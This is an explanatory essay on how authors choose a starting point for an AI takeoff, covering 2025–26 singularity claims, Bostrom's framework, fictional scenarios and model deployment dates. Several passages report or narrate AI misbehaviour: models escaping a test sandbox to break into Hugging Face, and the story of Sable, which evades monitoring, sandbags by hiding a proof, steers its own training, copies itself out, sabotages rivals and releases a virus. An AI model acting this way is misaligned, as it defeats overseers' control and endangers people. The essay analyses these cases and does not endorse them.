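# When does an AI takeoff start? How the choice of starting point shapes forecasts and arguments about sudden change

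## What is a takeoff, and why do people disagree about whether one has started?

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster than it was before. People who expect one usually do so because of feedback, in which AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems, and the better systems then help more. To say when a takeoff began, how long it will last or whether it came suddenly, an author needs a starting milestone, which is an event or measured level to count from, and authors choose very different ones. This became a public dispute in 2025 and 2026 because the heads of several leading AI companies announced that the takeoff, or the "singularity", was already under way.

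### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). His evidence was fairly modest. He said scientists were reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive, and that existing tools would help his industry build better AI systems. He granted that this was a long way from an AI rewriting its own code unaided, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". On 25 July 2026 he went further on the *Relentless* podcast, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

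Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has announced the singularity at least four times. In a podcast in early January 2026 he said "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to a point of no return, as LaPresse (2026) reported. On 31 January, after AI agents had begun posting to one another on a new social network, he called it "just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity". On 22 November he again welcomed the world to the singularity and added that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, worked out together with Claude. Musk's post named no model and gave no evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026)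 points out. His statements are consistent if the singularity is a period with early and late stages, but not if it is a threshold crossed once. Musk also has a poor record of predicting AI progress. According to Electrek (2026), he predicted in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when 2025 ended without it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke more cautiously, telling Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 that "We're at the foothills of the singularity." In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he told Albergotti (2026) that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in", and that 2026 felt like its beginning because AI agents and AI coding were starting to work properly. In a conversation at Stanford, he said that "Ten years from now, I think we'll realize" where we were standing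 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complained that none of these executives had defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tries several definitions. If it means technology beyond human control, people can still switch the systems off. If it means a merger of human brains and computers, that hasn't happened either. If it means machines that can do anything an expert can do and much more, he counts at most two tasks that current AI can do from a list of ten in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He concedes that Hassabis's "foothills" is a safer claim, and he doubts that later generations will pick out any single moment.

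Much of the July argument was about an incident OpenAI had disclosed, in which two of its models escaped a sealed environment during an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said the test environment was badly built and the incident was not evidence of superintelligence. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that a singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. He said these models were pursuing a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

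Crowcroft also conceded that the point at which AI improvements come mainly from using AI is "a thing slowly arriving". He doesn't find this remarkable, since people have always used tools to make better tools, from flint to compilers (programs that turn human-written code into machine instructions).

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that a singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything", and that people will be able to identify it only in hindsight. From any position on an exponential curve, he said, the road ahead looks impossibly steep and the road behind looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are. Altman uses the same picture to reassure people, saying that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". The picture better supports Seth's point, because a quantity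 that doubles every year has the same shape from every year once the axis is rescaled, so no point on the curve is the start of anything. If progress follows one smooth exponential, Altman needs a reason other than the curve to say that the takeoff has started, and his is the use of AI in AI research.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, apply a stricter test. They require a system that repeatedly improves itself and that exceeds human intelligence, and they find neither. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and a better model needs a new training run that people set up. Their point that people start and steer the improvement process is strong, but their point about fixed parameters is weaker, because a model that cannot change itself might still design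 its replacement.

| Speaker | What would mark the start | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (2025) | People use AI to build better AI | Yes |
| Musk | AI passes a point of no return (January 2026); AI is superhuman at many things (July) | Yes |
| Hassabis | An era opens in which agents and AI coding work | Yes, barely |
| Crowcroft | AI improvements come mainly from AI | Slowly arriving |
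| Jackson | AI sets its own goals and sustains itself | No |
| Marcus | AI exceeds every expert, or escapes human control | No |
| Seth | AI is good at everything and changes everything | No |
| Riemer and Peter | A system repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence | No |

Altman and Crowcroft hardly disagree about what is happening. Both think that engineers now use AI to improve AI, but Altman calls that a takeoff and Crowcroft calls it engineering. Altman and Seth also disagree mostly about the definition of a takeoff.

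Some of the disagreement is about facts, though. One question is whether people can still switch the systems off, and the evidence from July indicates that they can. Another is how much AI speeds up AI research. Good evidence on this came only in November 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risk, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that human researchers still controlled the process. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that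 METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

So the kind of start Altman meant looks better supported at the end of 2026 than it did when he announced it. METR's finding isn't evidence for or against the kinds of start Marcus and Seth have in mind.

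### The words

"Takeoff" has more than one meaning. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) defines it as the moment AI begins to self-improve. But people often argue about fast and slow takeoffs, and a moment has no length, so it is clearer to use the word for the period from a chosen starting milestone to a chosen end milestone.

"Singularity" has a mathematical sense and a popular one, in which it means the point past which people can no longer predict AI-driven change. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993, as Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recounts. Vinge thought superhumanly intelligent machines would make the old ways of understanding the world useless. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later used the word for a merger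 of people and computers around 2045, the source of one of Marcus's definitions.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. Suppose something doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The doubling times add up to eight years (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …), and the quantity passes every finite value before the eight years are over. The curve is a hyperbola, y = C/(T − t), where t is the time, T is the date of the singularity and C is a constant. Each time the remaining time, T − t, halves, y doubles. An exponential stays finite at every date because its doubling time is constant. Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted a hyperbola to several measures of AI and got a date in 2034. He says "the model breaks" at that date and either something new happens or growth levels off, so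 he doesn't expect the measures to become infinite. None of the executives was talking about this kind of singularity.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation in AI capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The feedback loop behind it, in which more capable AI speeds up AI improvement, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Authors disagree about how much of the loop must run without people. The Indian Express reserves the term for an AI that develops its own successor with no human intervention, which is far more than the early form Altman calls "larval". Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower level of capability, at which AI can do roughly the range of cognitive work that people can. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either.

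Uplift is how many times faster AI research and development (AI R&D) goes with AI help than without it. It is easy to confuse with how productive people feel. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, on average, while the benchmark scores rose about twice as fast as before. These can both be true, because if AI made half the work on a project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only about 1.8 times faster. In a survey of AI use published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. These are also self-estimates, and METR gives reasons to suspect that they are too high.

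### Good's argument

The argument for expecting a takeoff goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. It has the following steps.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
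4. Those machines could design better ones again. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half the size of the one before: 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The machines keep getting better forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires gains that come quickly and stay large as the problems get harder. Good's argument gives no reason to expect such gains, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

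Good's argument assumes a machine that surpasses people at everything, but steps 3 and 4 rely only on its skill at designing machines. This affects how well the replies to Musk and Altman work. After Musk's post in November, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that AI still can't drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange. LeCun's objection is a fair reply to the claim that superintelligence has arrived, and so is Seth's remark that current systems excel at coding and mathematical proofs but reason poorly about everyday things. Both are much weaker replies to the claim that a feedback loop has started, because coding and mathematics are a large part of AI research and driving isn't. The AI Futures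 Project, a forecasting group, forecasts separate dates for an AI that can take over AI research and an AI that can automate all white-collar work.

### Three jobs for a starting point

People want a starting point for different purposes, and the purposes call for different things.

One use of a starting point is to measure how long a takeoff takes. Anyone who says that a takeoff took 18 months needs a date to count from. An arbitrary date will do if it is exact, just as people count age from birth even though growth began earlier.

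Another way to choose a starting point is to name the event that caused the acceleration. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an example. Knowing the exact date of such an event is of little use if the acceleration would have happened without it.

The third is to tell people when to act. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has set such a threshold for itself, the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. A signal of this sort has to come early, and may even have to come before any acceleration if the precautions take a long time to put in place.

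One event need not serve all three purposes, and at Anthropic none seems to have done so. The company's scores began to climb faster around October 2025, so that is a reasonable date to start counting from, but AI help was probably not the main cause then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, but thinks other factors likely played a larger part in late 2025. As for the signal, Anthropic did not believe in August 2026 that its models had reached the line, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

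### Candidates and tests

Five moments recur as candidates for the start of a takeoff:

- a developer first deploys a sufficiently capable system, to the public or inside the company;
- an AI system first helps with the research that improves AI;
- an AI system first builds another AI system, its successor;
- the feedback becomes self-sustaining, so that progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing;
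- some measure of AI progress visibly rises faster than its earlier trend.

Musk's "point of no return" is missing from the list because it better describes the end of a takeoff than the start. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several things people mean when they ask how long there is left, including the time until humans are out of the loop in AI R&D and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If the second of these marks the start of a takeoff, the start comes too late to serve as a warning.

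Four questions help in judging the candidates.

People may not be able to tell that a takeoff has started. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller who crosses the event horizon is cut off for ever but everything still seems the same. Vinge expected that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved. A few months of data are also rarely enough to settle the question. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined a possible acceleration in 2026 and found it "too early to tell", partly because the most striking model was a single data point. Access to data matters too, since METR's figures rest partly on three unreleased models that nobody outside Anthropic could have plotted without the company's permission.

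**Does it happen only once?** Companies deploy new systems every few months. AI help with AI research comes in degrees, and on Crowcroft's view it is continuous with ordinary programming tools. Repeated or gradual changes like these can mark a starting date only if someone sets a threshold, and the date then depends on the threshold chosen.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. To identify the cause of an acceleration, one has to say what would have happened without that cause.

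A small change in how a takeoff is defined or measured can change whether it counts as having started. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace of progress, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. If a takeoff starts when progress reaches twice its old speed, then it started before November 2026 by some of these calculations and was still far off by others.

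## Where do well-known takeoff accounts begin, and why there?

Five accounts have done much to shape how people picture a takeoff: an essay by Vernor Vinge, a philosophical analysis by Nick Bostrom, and three stories about imaginary machines. They start at very different points, from an ordinary product release to the arrival of a superhuman mind, and their writers chose those points for different reasons.

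### A surprise in the laboratory

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) starts from the arrival of an intelligence greater than any human's. Vinge lists four ways this might happen: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; people might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

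Vinge started with the creation of greater-than-human intelligence because he thought it would cause everything that followed. He reasoned that progress driven by such an intelligence would be much faster, and that some of it would consist of making still more intelligent entities in still less time. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind when he spoke of a singularity. In Vinge's view, without superhuman minds people would get "a glut of technical riches" but no singularity.

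He also expects computers to be substantially more powerful than a human brain before anyone gets the software right, because writing it is likely to involve many false starts. Much of the suddenness comes from this assumption. If the hardware is already powerful enough, the last step is a change to a program, which researchers might make while "just tweaking some parameters". A month or two later, or perhaps a day or two, the world would be in what he calls the Post-Human era.

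Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster, before the event. He treated these changes as symptoms of its approach. Someone who counted the takeoff from these symptoms would find that it lasted decades.

One of his four routes, linking people and computers, doesn't fit the picture of a sudden takeoff. He called this "intelligence amplification" and said in 1993 that it was already happening, mostly without its developers recognising it. He thought it was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. If people become superhuman through many small improvements to networks and interfaces, it is hard to see which improvement would be the triggering event.

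### Bostrom's clock

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the takeoff a start, an end and a length. It plots the capability of the most advanced AI system against time and marks three levels. The lowest is the human baseline, what a typical adult can do with the information and technology available in a developed country. The next is the civilization baseline, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The highest is strong superintelligence, which is vastly greater than that combined capability. Bostrom fixes the first two levels at their 2014 values, so they don't change even if people become more capable.

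Bostrom starts the takeoff when a system reaches the human baseline and ends it when the system attains strong superintelligence. People tend to confuse how long it will take to build a machine with human-level general intelligence with how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence. Bostrom chose this starting point to separate the two questions. Only the second is about the takeoff, so someone who thinks human-level intelligence is a century away can still expect the takeoff to last a weekend.

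Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He divides them this way because the time available limits how people could respond. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties and try one approach after another. Over months or years, they would mostly have to rely on the institutions and security systems they already had. In a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing until it was too late, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, though he admits that a fast or moderate one has no precedent, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries.

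His reasons rest on a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. Crossover is the point at which the system supplies more of the effort than the project and the rest of the world combined.

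Before crossover, a smarter system adds only a little to the total effort to improve it, although people may add a lot as the project looks more promising and attracts money and staff. After crossover, any gain in the system's ability produces a roughly proportional gain in that effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, and Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios.

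*Superintelligence 6*, a post from a 2014 reading group on the book, illustrates how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast as before. To get near crossover, Google would need to supply almost everything its employees use at work. Then a 10% improvement across all its products might make its employees close to 10% more productive.

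By Bostrom's formula, progress at crossover is only twice as fast as it would be without the system, because the system then supplies as much effort as everyone else combined. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was only slightly below that, so the company might be fairly close to crossover, even though its models can't do everything a typical adult can.

That comparison is crude. It treats human and machine effort as interchangeable, and it leaves out chipmakers and others outside Anthropic who help improve the models. Bostrom also requires the system to dominate on all significant dimensions of improvement, and people still control the process at Anthropic. But the comparison suggests crossover could come before the human baseline, whereas Bostrom places it during the takeoff.

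### Are both ends arbitrary?

A common objection to Bostrom's definition is that its start and end points don't correspond to real events. Tobias Baumann, who writes about risks from advanced AI, argues that AI will probably surpass people in some domains long before others, so there will be no moment when it reaches "human level". In late 2026, for example, AI excelled at mathematics but, as LeCun pointed out, still couldn't drive in all conditions. Whether the takeoff had started by then depends on how much weight someone gives each skill.

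The end of the takeoff is no better defined. "Vastly" could mean ten times humanity's combined capability or a million times, and a higher threshold makes the takeoff longer. Because the levels are anchored to 2014, an AI could also finish its takeoff before reaching crossover. If people and their tools keep improving, an AI needs to supply more and more effort to reach crossover, but the level that counts as strong superintelligence stays the same.

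Some of Bostrom's examples are hard to fit to his definition. In one, programmers spend years without finding a key insight, and when they find it, the AI jumps from below human level to far above it without passing through the levels between. The takeoff would then start and end at the same moment. In another, an AI has a specialised part and a general-purpose part, and its performance depends on whichever is better. The general part improves quickly for some time, but the AI's overall performance doesn't change until that part overtakes the specialised one. Someone who tested only the whole system would date the start later than someone who could examine its parts.

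In Bostrom's defence, his bands are so wide that the start and end points can be quite vague. Moving either one by a few months doesn't turn a takeoff of 50 years into one of two days. But the vagueness matters more if AI passes the human level unevenly. If its first important skills reach that level five years before its last ones, and superintelligence follows a day after the last, then the takeoff took either five years (moderate) or a day (fast), depending on which skills mark its start.

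I think a more serious problem arises when an author imagines a machine reaching human level with easy improvements still available. Bostrom describes a system that reads as well as a ten-year-old but far faster than any person. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a participant asked why such a system wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of text from the start, long before the models match people at most things. Bostrom's starting point made this gain look like part of the takeoff, although most of it came earlier in practice.

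### Three stories

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omegas, a secret team inside a technology company (the story also appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*). The Omegas have built an AI called Prometheus. They used Good's argument as a plan, so they made Prometheus extraordinary at programming AI systems but left it far worse than people at many other things. At 9 o'clock on a Friday morning, they set it to work on itself.

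At that point Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at programming AI but vastly faster. It finishes its first redesign by 10 a.m. By 2 p.m. the fifth version has far exceeded the team's benchmarks, and by nightfall the team is using it to earn money through online piecework. On Sunday night they watch a film it has made.

Before the Friday, Prometheus already has its own computer cluster and an offline copy of much of the web. The Omegas have spent months creating thousands of fake accounts and setting up shell companies, and they have a website ready for a media business. Only the Omegas know what has happened. The rest of the world sees a successful entertainment company and then an astonishing boom in new technology, and when people start to speculate about powerful AI, the Omegas spread disinformation. The story ends years later with a single power running the planet.

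By Bostrom's definition, this takeoff hasn't yet started when Prometheus first redesigns itself, because Prometheus is still well below the human baseline in areas such as social skills. But it already does nearly all the work of improving itself, so it is past crossover from the first morning. Tegmark wanted to dramatise Good's argument, which depends only on an AI's skill at designing machines.

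Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) begin *AI 2027* much less dramatically, in mid-2025. In the opening section, "Stumbling Agents", the world first sees AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on a computer. They published the scenario on 3 April 2025, only months before it begins, and assumed nothing at the start beyond the AI industry as it already was.

The scenario then follows OpenBrain, an imaginary company that builds each model partly to help with research on the next. By early 2026, AI help makes its algorithmic progress about 50% faster. OpenBrain's staff notice first, then the US government and Chinese spies. The public learns how far AI has advanced only in late 2027, when a whistleblower talks to a newspaper. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company races ahead and its AI eventually wipes out humanity, and in the other, the company slows down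 and people stay in control.

AI 2027 opens with the arrival of agents because it is a month-by-month forecast and has to connect to the present. Their arrival isn't meant to be the cause of what follows, and removing that scene wouldn't change much. AI 2027 measures takeoff from a later milestone, an AI that can do the work of the best programmers.

The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) begins just after a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable. As a test, Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to work on hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

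In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable starts with three abilities that the leading models of 2025 lacked. It has a long-term memory somewhat like a person's, it reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and it performs better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists these abilities and compares the book with a video retelling. The retelling leaves out all three because its makers wanted to show that the story doesn't depend on a major technical breakthrough.

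During the night Sable's way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's monitoring stops working, and it forms a plan to escape. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back to avoid attention. The next morning the engineers are pleased with the results and reinforce the thinking that produced them. Days later they release Sable to business customers. Sable steals a copy of itself, acquires money and followers, and sabotages rival AI companies. Intelligence agencies sometimes notice a skilled intruder but blame foreign hackers. Months later a virus Sable designed spreads around the world.

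For three years Sable can't make itself much smarter without risking that the retrained version will want different things. Once it understands its own thinking well enough to redesign itself safely, it does so repeatedly and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares put recursive self-improvement near the end of the story, whereas Tegmark puts it in the first hour.

It is also hard to say when Sable reaches crossover. Bostrom's definition depends on whether the system or other people do most of the work of improving it, and here both contribute. On the first morning, Galvanic's engineers run the training that improves Sable, but Sable has deliberately repeated certain thoughts so that this training will strengthen them.

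### What is taking off?

These accounts also differ in what they measure. Bostrom measures the intelligence of the leading system. Others look at the economy. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI could double world output in a matter of months, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff by how the doubling time of world output shrinks. Baumann prefers to track how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of economic activity. Others ask whether AI progress has jumped above its earlier trend, or compare the length of the takeoff with the amount of work needed to make the systems safe.

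The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of start. If we count from the same Friday each time, the takeoff in Tegmark's story is well under way within hours when measured by Prometheus' skill at programming AI, but it takes months when measured by the Omegas' income and years when measured by control of the world economy. The Omegas soon make about $1 million a day, and their media company makes $10 million a day within a month of its launch and over $100 million a day after three months.

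Authors also disagree about how much of the world takes part in a takeoff. Yudkowsky has long argued that takeoff would be local, with one AI rapidly outgrowing everyone else's ability to control it, a scenario often called "foom". Hanson doesn't think any one project will get that far ahead or account for most of the growth. People sometimes call his view "slow takeoff", which is misleading, since the economy he describes would double every few months, faster than any in history.

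Eric Drexler, who expects AI to develop as a large collection of specialised services, points out that technology already helps people make better technology. He sees self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving itself with almost no outside help. If he is right, takeoff may be a gradual shift towards the latter, with no first event to mark its start.

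Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about one machine, but that doesn't necessarily commit them to a local takeoff. In a footnote, they say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs instead. They also say they mean only the story's ending as a prediction. So critics who call Sable's overnight run unrealistic haven't yet answered the book's main claim.

### Moving the opening scene

Where an account begins can affect what kind of cause readers look for, even when the underlying events are much the same. Readers are more likely to look for a sudden cause in one place if the account begins when someone switches on a machine than if it begins with a company getting steadily faster, which suggests a gradual cause with many people contributing to it.

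*Superintelligence 6* uses a simple mathematical model to compare two imaginary projects. Both start one tenth as large as the rest of the world and grow at the same initial pace. One supplies all its own inputs from the beginning, so it starts at crossover. The other gets most of its inputs from the rest of the world. The self-supplying project runs away much sooner and more abruptly, while the other doesn't reach crossover until it is as large as the rest of the world. Anyone who starts an account at crossover has therefore already assumed much of the suddenness.

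Tegmark's story shows how much the opening matters, because it includes enough background to begin earlier. It could begin on the day the Omegas decide to make Prometheus good at programming AI. Most of their colleagues think they are dreamers but like the improved algorithms the team sometimes shares. Each version of Prometheus is better at programming than the last. In the last few months, the team sets up fake accounts and shell companies, and one Friday it hands the rest of the work over to Prometheus.

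In this version, the takeoff lasts months or years instead of a weekend. Its cause is a decision about what to build, and Friday is only the day the team stops doing the programming. People also have more chances to notice. A colleague might wonder where the better algorithms come from, or an accountant might ask about the computer cluster.

The earlier start also raises the question of why the Omegas in the original weren't already using a weaker version of Prometheus. When they launch it, Prometheus is slightly worse than they are at programming AI but can do thousands of person-years of work in the time it takes them to have a drink. A version from a month earlier would presumably have been a little worse and just as fast. If they had been using it, AI research inside the team would have sped up well before the Friday, and the launch would have looked like one more step. The sharp start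 therefore depends on their leaving a very useful tool idle until it was nearly as good as they were.

Even with the opening moved, Prometheus still redesigns itself in an hour, and the people outside the company have no idea what is going on. Readers who worry about how little time there would be to react on the Friday have the same reason to worry in either version.

In a supplement to the book, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story could then have gone straight from the start of the overnight run to superintelligence, skipping three years. They consider that version entirely plausible, but they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario and thought a faster one would feel less believable. The three years are therefore partly a storytelling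 choice, not an estimate of how long a takeoff would last. AI in Context made a similar change in its retelling, where Sable adjusts its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) instead of influencing training that the engineers will carry out later, as it does in the book.

But a takeoff that begins gradually doesn't necessarily involve the whole economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues' account starts with ordinary products and speeds up over months, but still centres on one company. And Sable, a single machine that someone switches on, takes years to become superintelligent. How sudden a takeoff is and how many projects take part are separate questions, even if a dramatic first scene makes them seem like one.

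The durations in the table are not directly comparable, since each author counts to a different end point.

| Account | First event | End point | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | A greater-than-human intelligence arrives | The Post-Human era | Perhaps a day or two, perhaps a month or two |
| Bostrom | An AI matches a typical adult in general ability | Strong superintelligence | Minutes to days (fast), months or years (moderate), decades or centuries (slow) |
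| Tegmark | The Omegas set Prometheus to redesign itself | One power runs the planet | One hour to the first redesign; more than two years to the end, with no exact total |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | The public sees its first AI agents | Superintelligence, followed by one of two endings | About two and a half years to superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Galvanic finishes training Sable and runs it overnight | Superintelligence and human extinction | Three years until Sable can redesign itself, then a rapid rise |

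## Does it start when a system is first deployed?

Kokotajlo and colleagues open their scenario with AI agents that the public can use, while Tegmark opens his with a machine that its makers never release. In both stories someone has put a system to work, so one could say that both takeoffs start with deployment. For a real model, that word covers four different dates:

- the end of training, when the developer stops adjusting the model's parameters;
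- first internal use, when the developer's own staff start working with the model;
- limited release, when selected customers or partners get access;
- general release, when anyone willing to pay can use it.

These dates can be months apart and don't always come in this order, and some models never reach the last two.

### Two models of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, the company's staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour check of whether the model might damage internal systems. Anthropic had not done this check with any earlier model. On 7 April, 42 days after staff got access, it announced access for a small number of partners, who could use Mythos only for cybersecurity. Anthropic decided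 against a general release, largely because the skills that help defenders find flaws would also help attackers.

The end of training is harder to date. Anthropic staff received an early version of Mythos in February, but most of the test results in the system card come from the final snapshot, the last saved copy of the model. Staff therefore seem to have been using Mythos before its training was complete.

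The dates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are less exact. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version had produced new results on ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had been open for at least a decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs*, 2026), so internal use had begun by then. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got access a day later, according to Notebookcheck, and Amazon opened the model to its cloud customers on 8 September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The limited release therefore came at least 33 days after internal use began, and the Amazon launch followed five days later.

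The first lag was probably longer than 33 days. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that OpenAI's staff got access to Astra in late July, because the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose at that time from roughly $150 to $600, measured at the prices customers pay. The jump could have other causes, such as researchers running more agents at once.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
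|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 24 February 2026 | By 1 August 2026 |
| End of training | Apparently after 24 February | No firm date |
| Limited release | 7 April | 3 September |
| General release | None | In stages from 4 September |
| Lag from internal use to limited release | 42 days | At least 33 days |

Even a general release can be partial. Plus subscribers could use Astra for long tasks and programming, but needed a more expensive plan to use it in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

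### Who needs which date?

A model can begin to speed up AI research as soon as AI researchers can use it. Many of them work for the company that made it, so Good's feedback loop doesn't need any customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, write code faster and run more experiments. The company believes this is speeding up research, but expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity.

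Models also help train other models. Mythos was trained partly on text that other models generated. Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models helped supervise in a significant way, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company can do all of this with models it has never sold.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, six days before it released the current version on 3 September. If Astra helped its developers prepare that run, dating the start of a takeoff from the release would exclude that help.

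Internal use can also shrink after it begins. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. Much of the research could evidently continue without Astra, so it would be misleading to treat the first internal use of one model as the moment when feedback begins.

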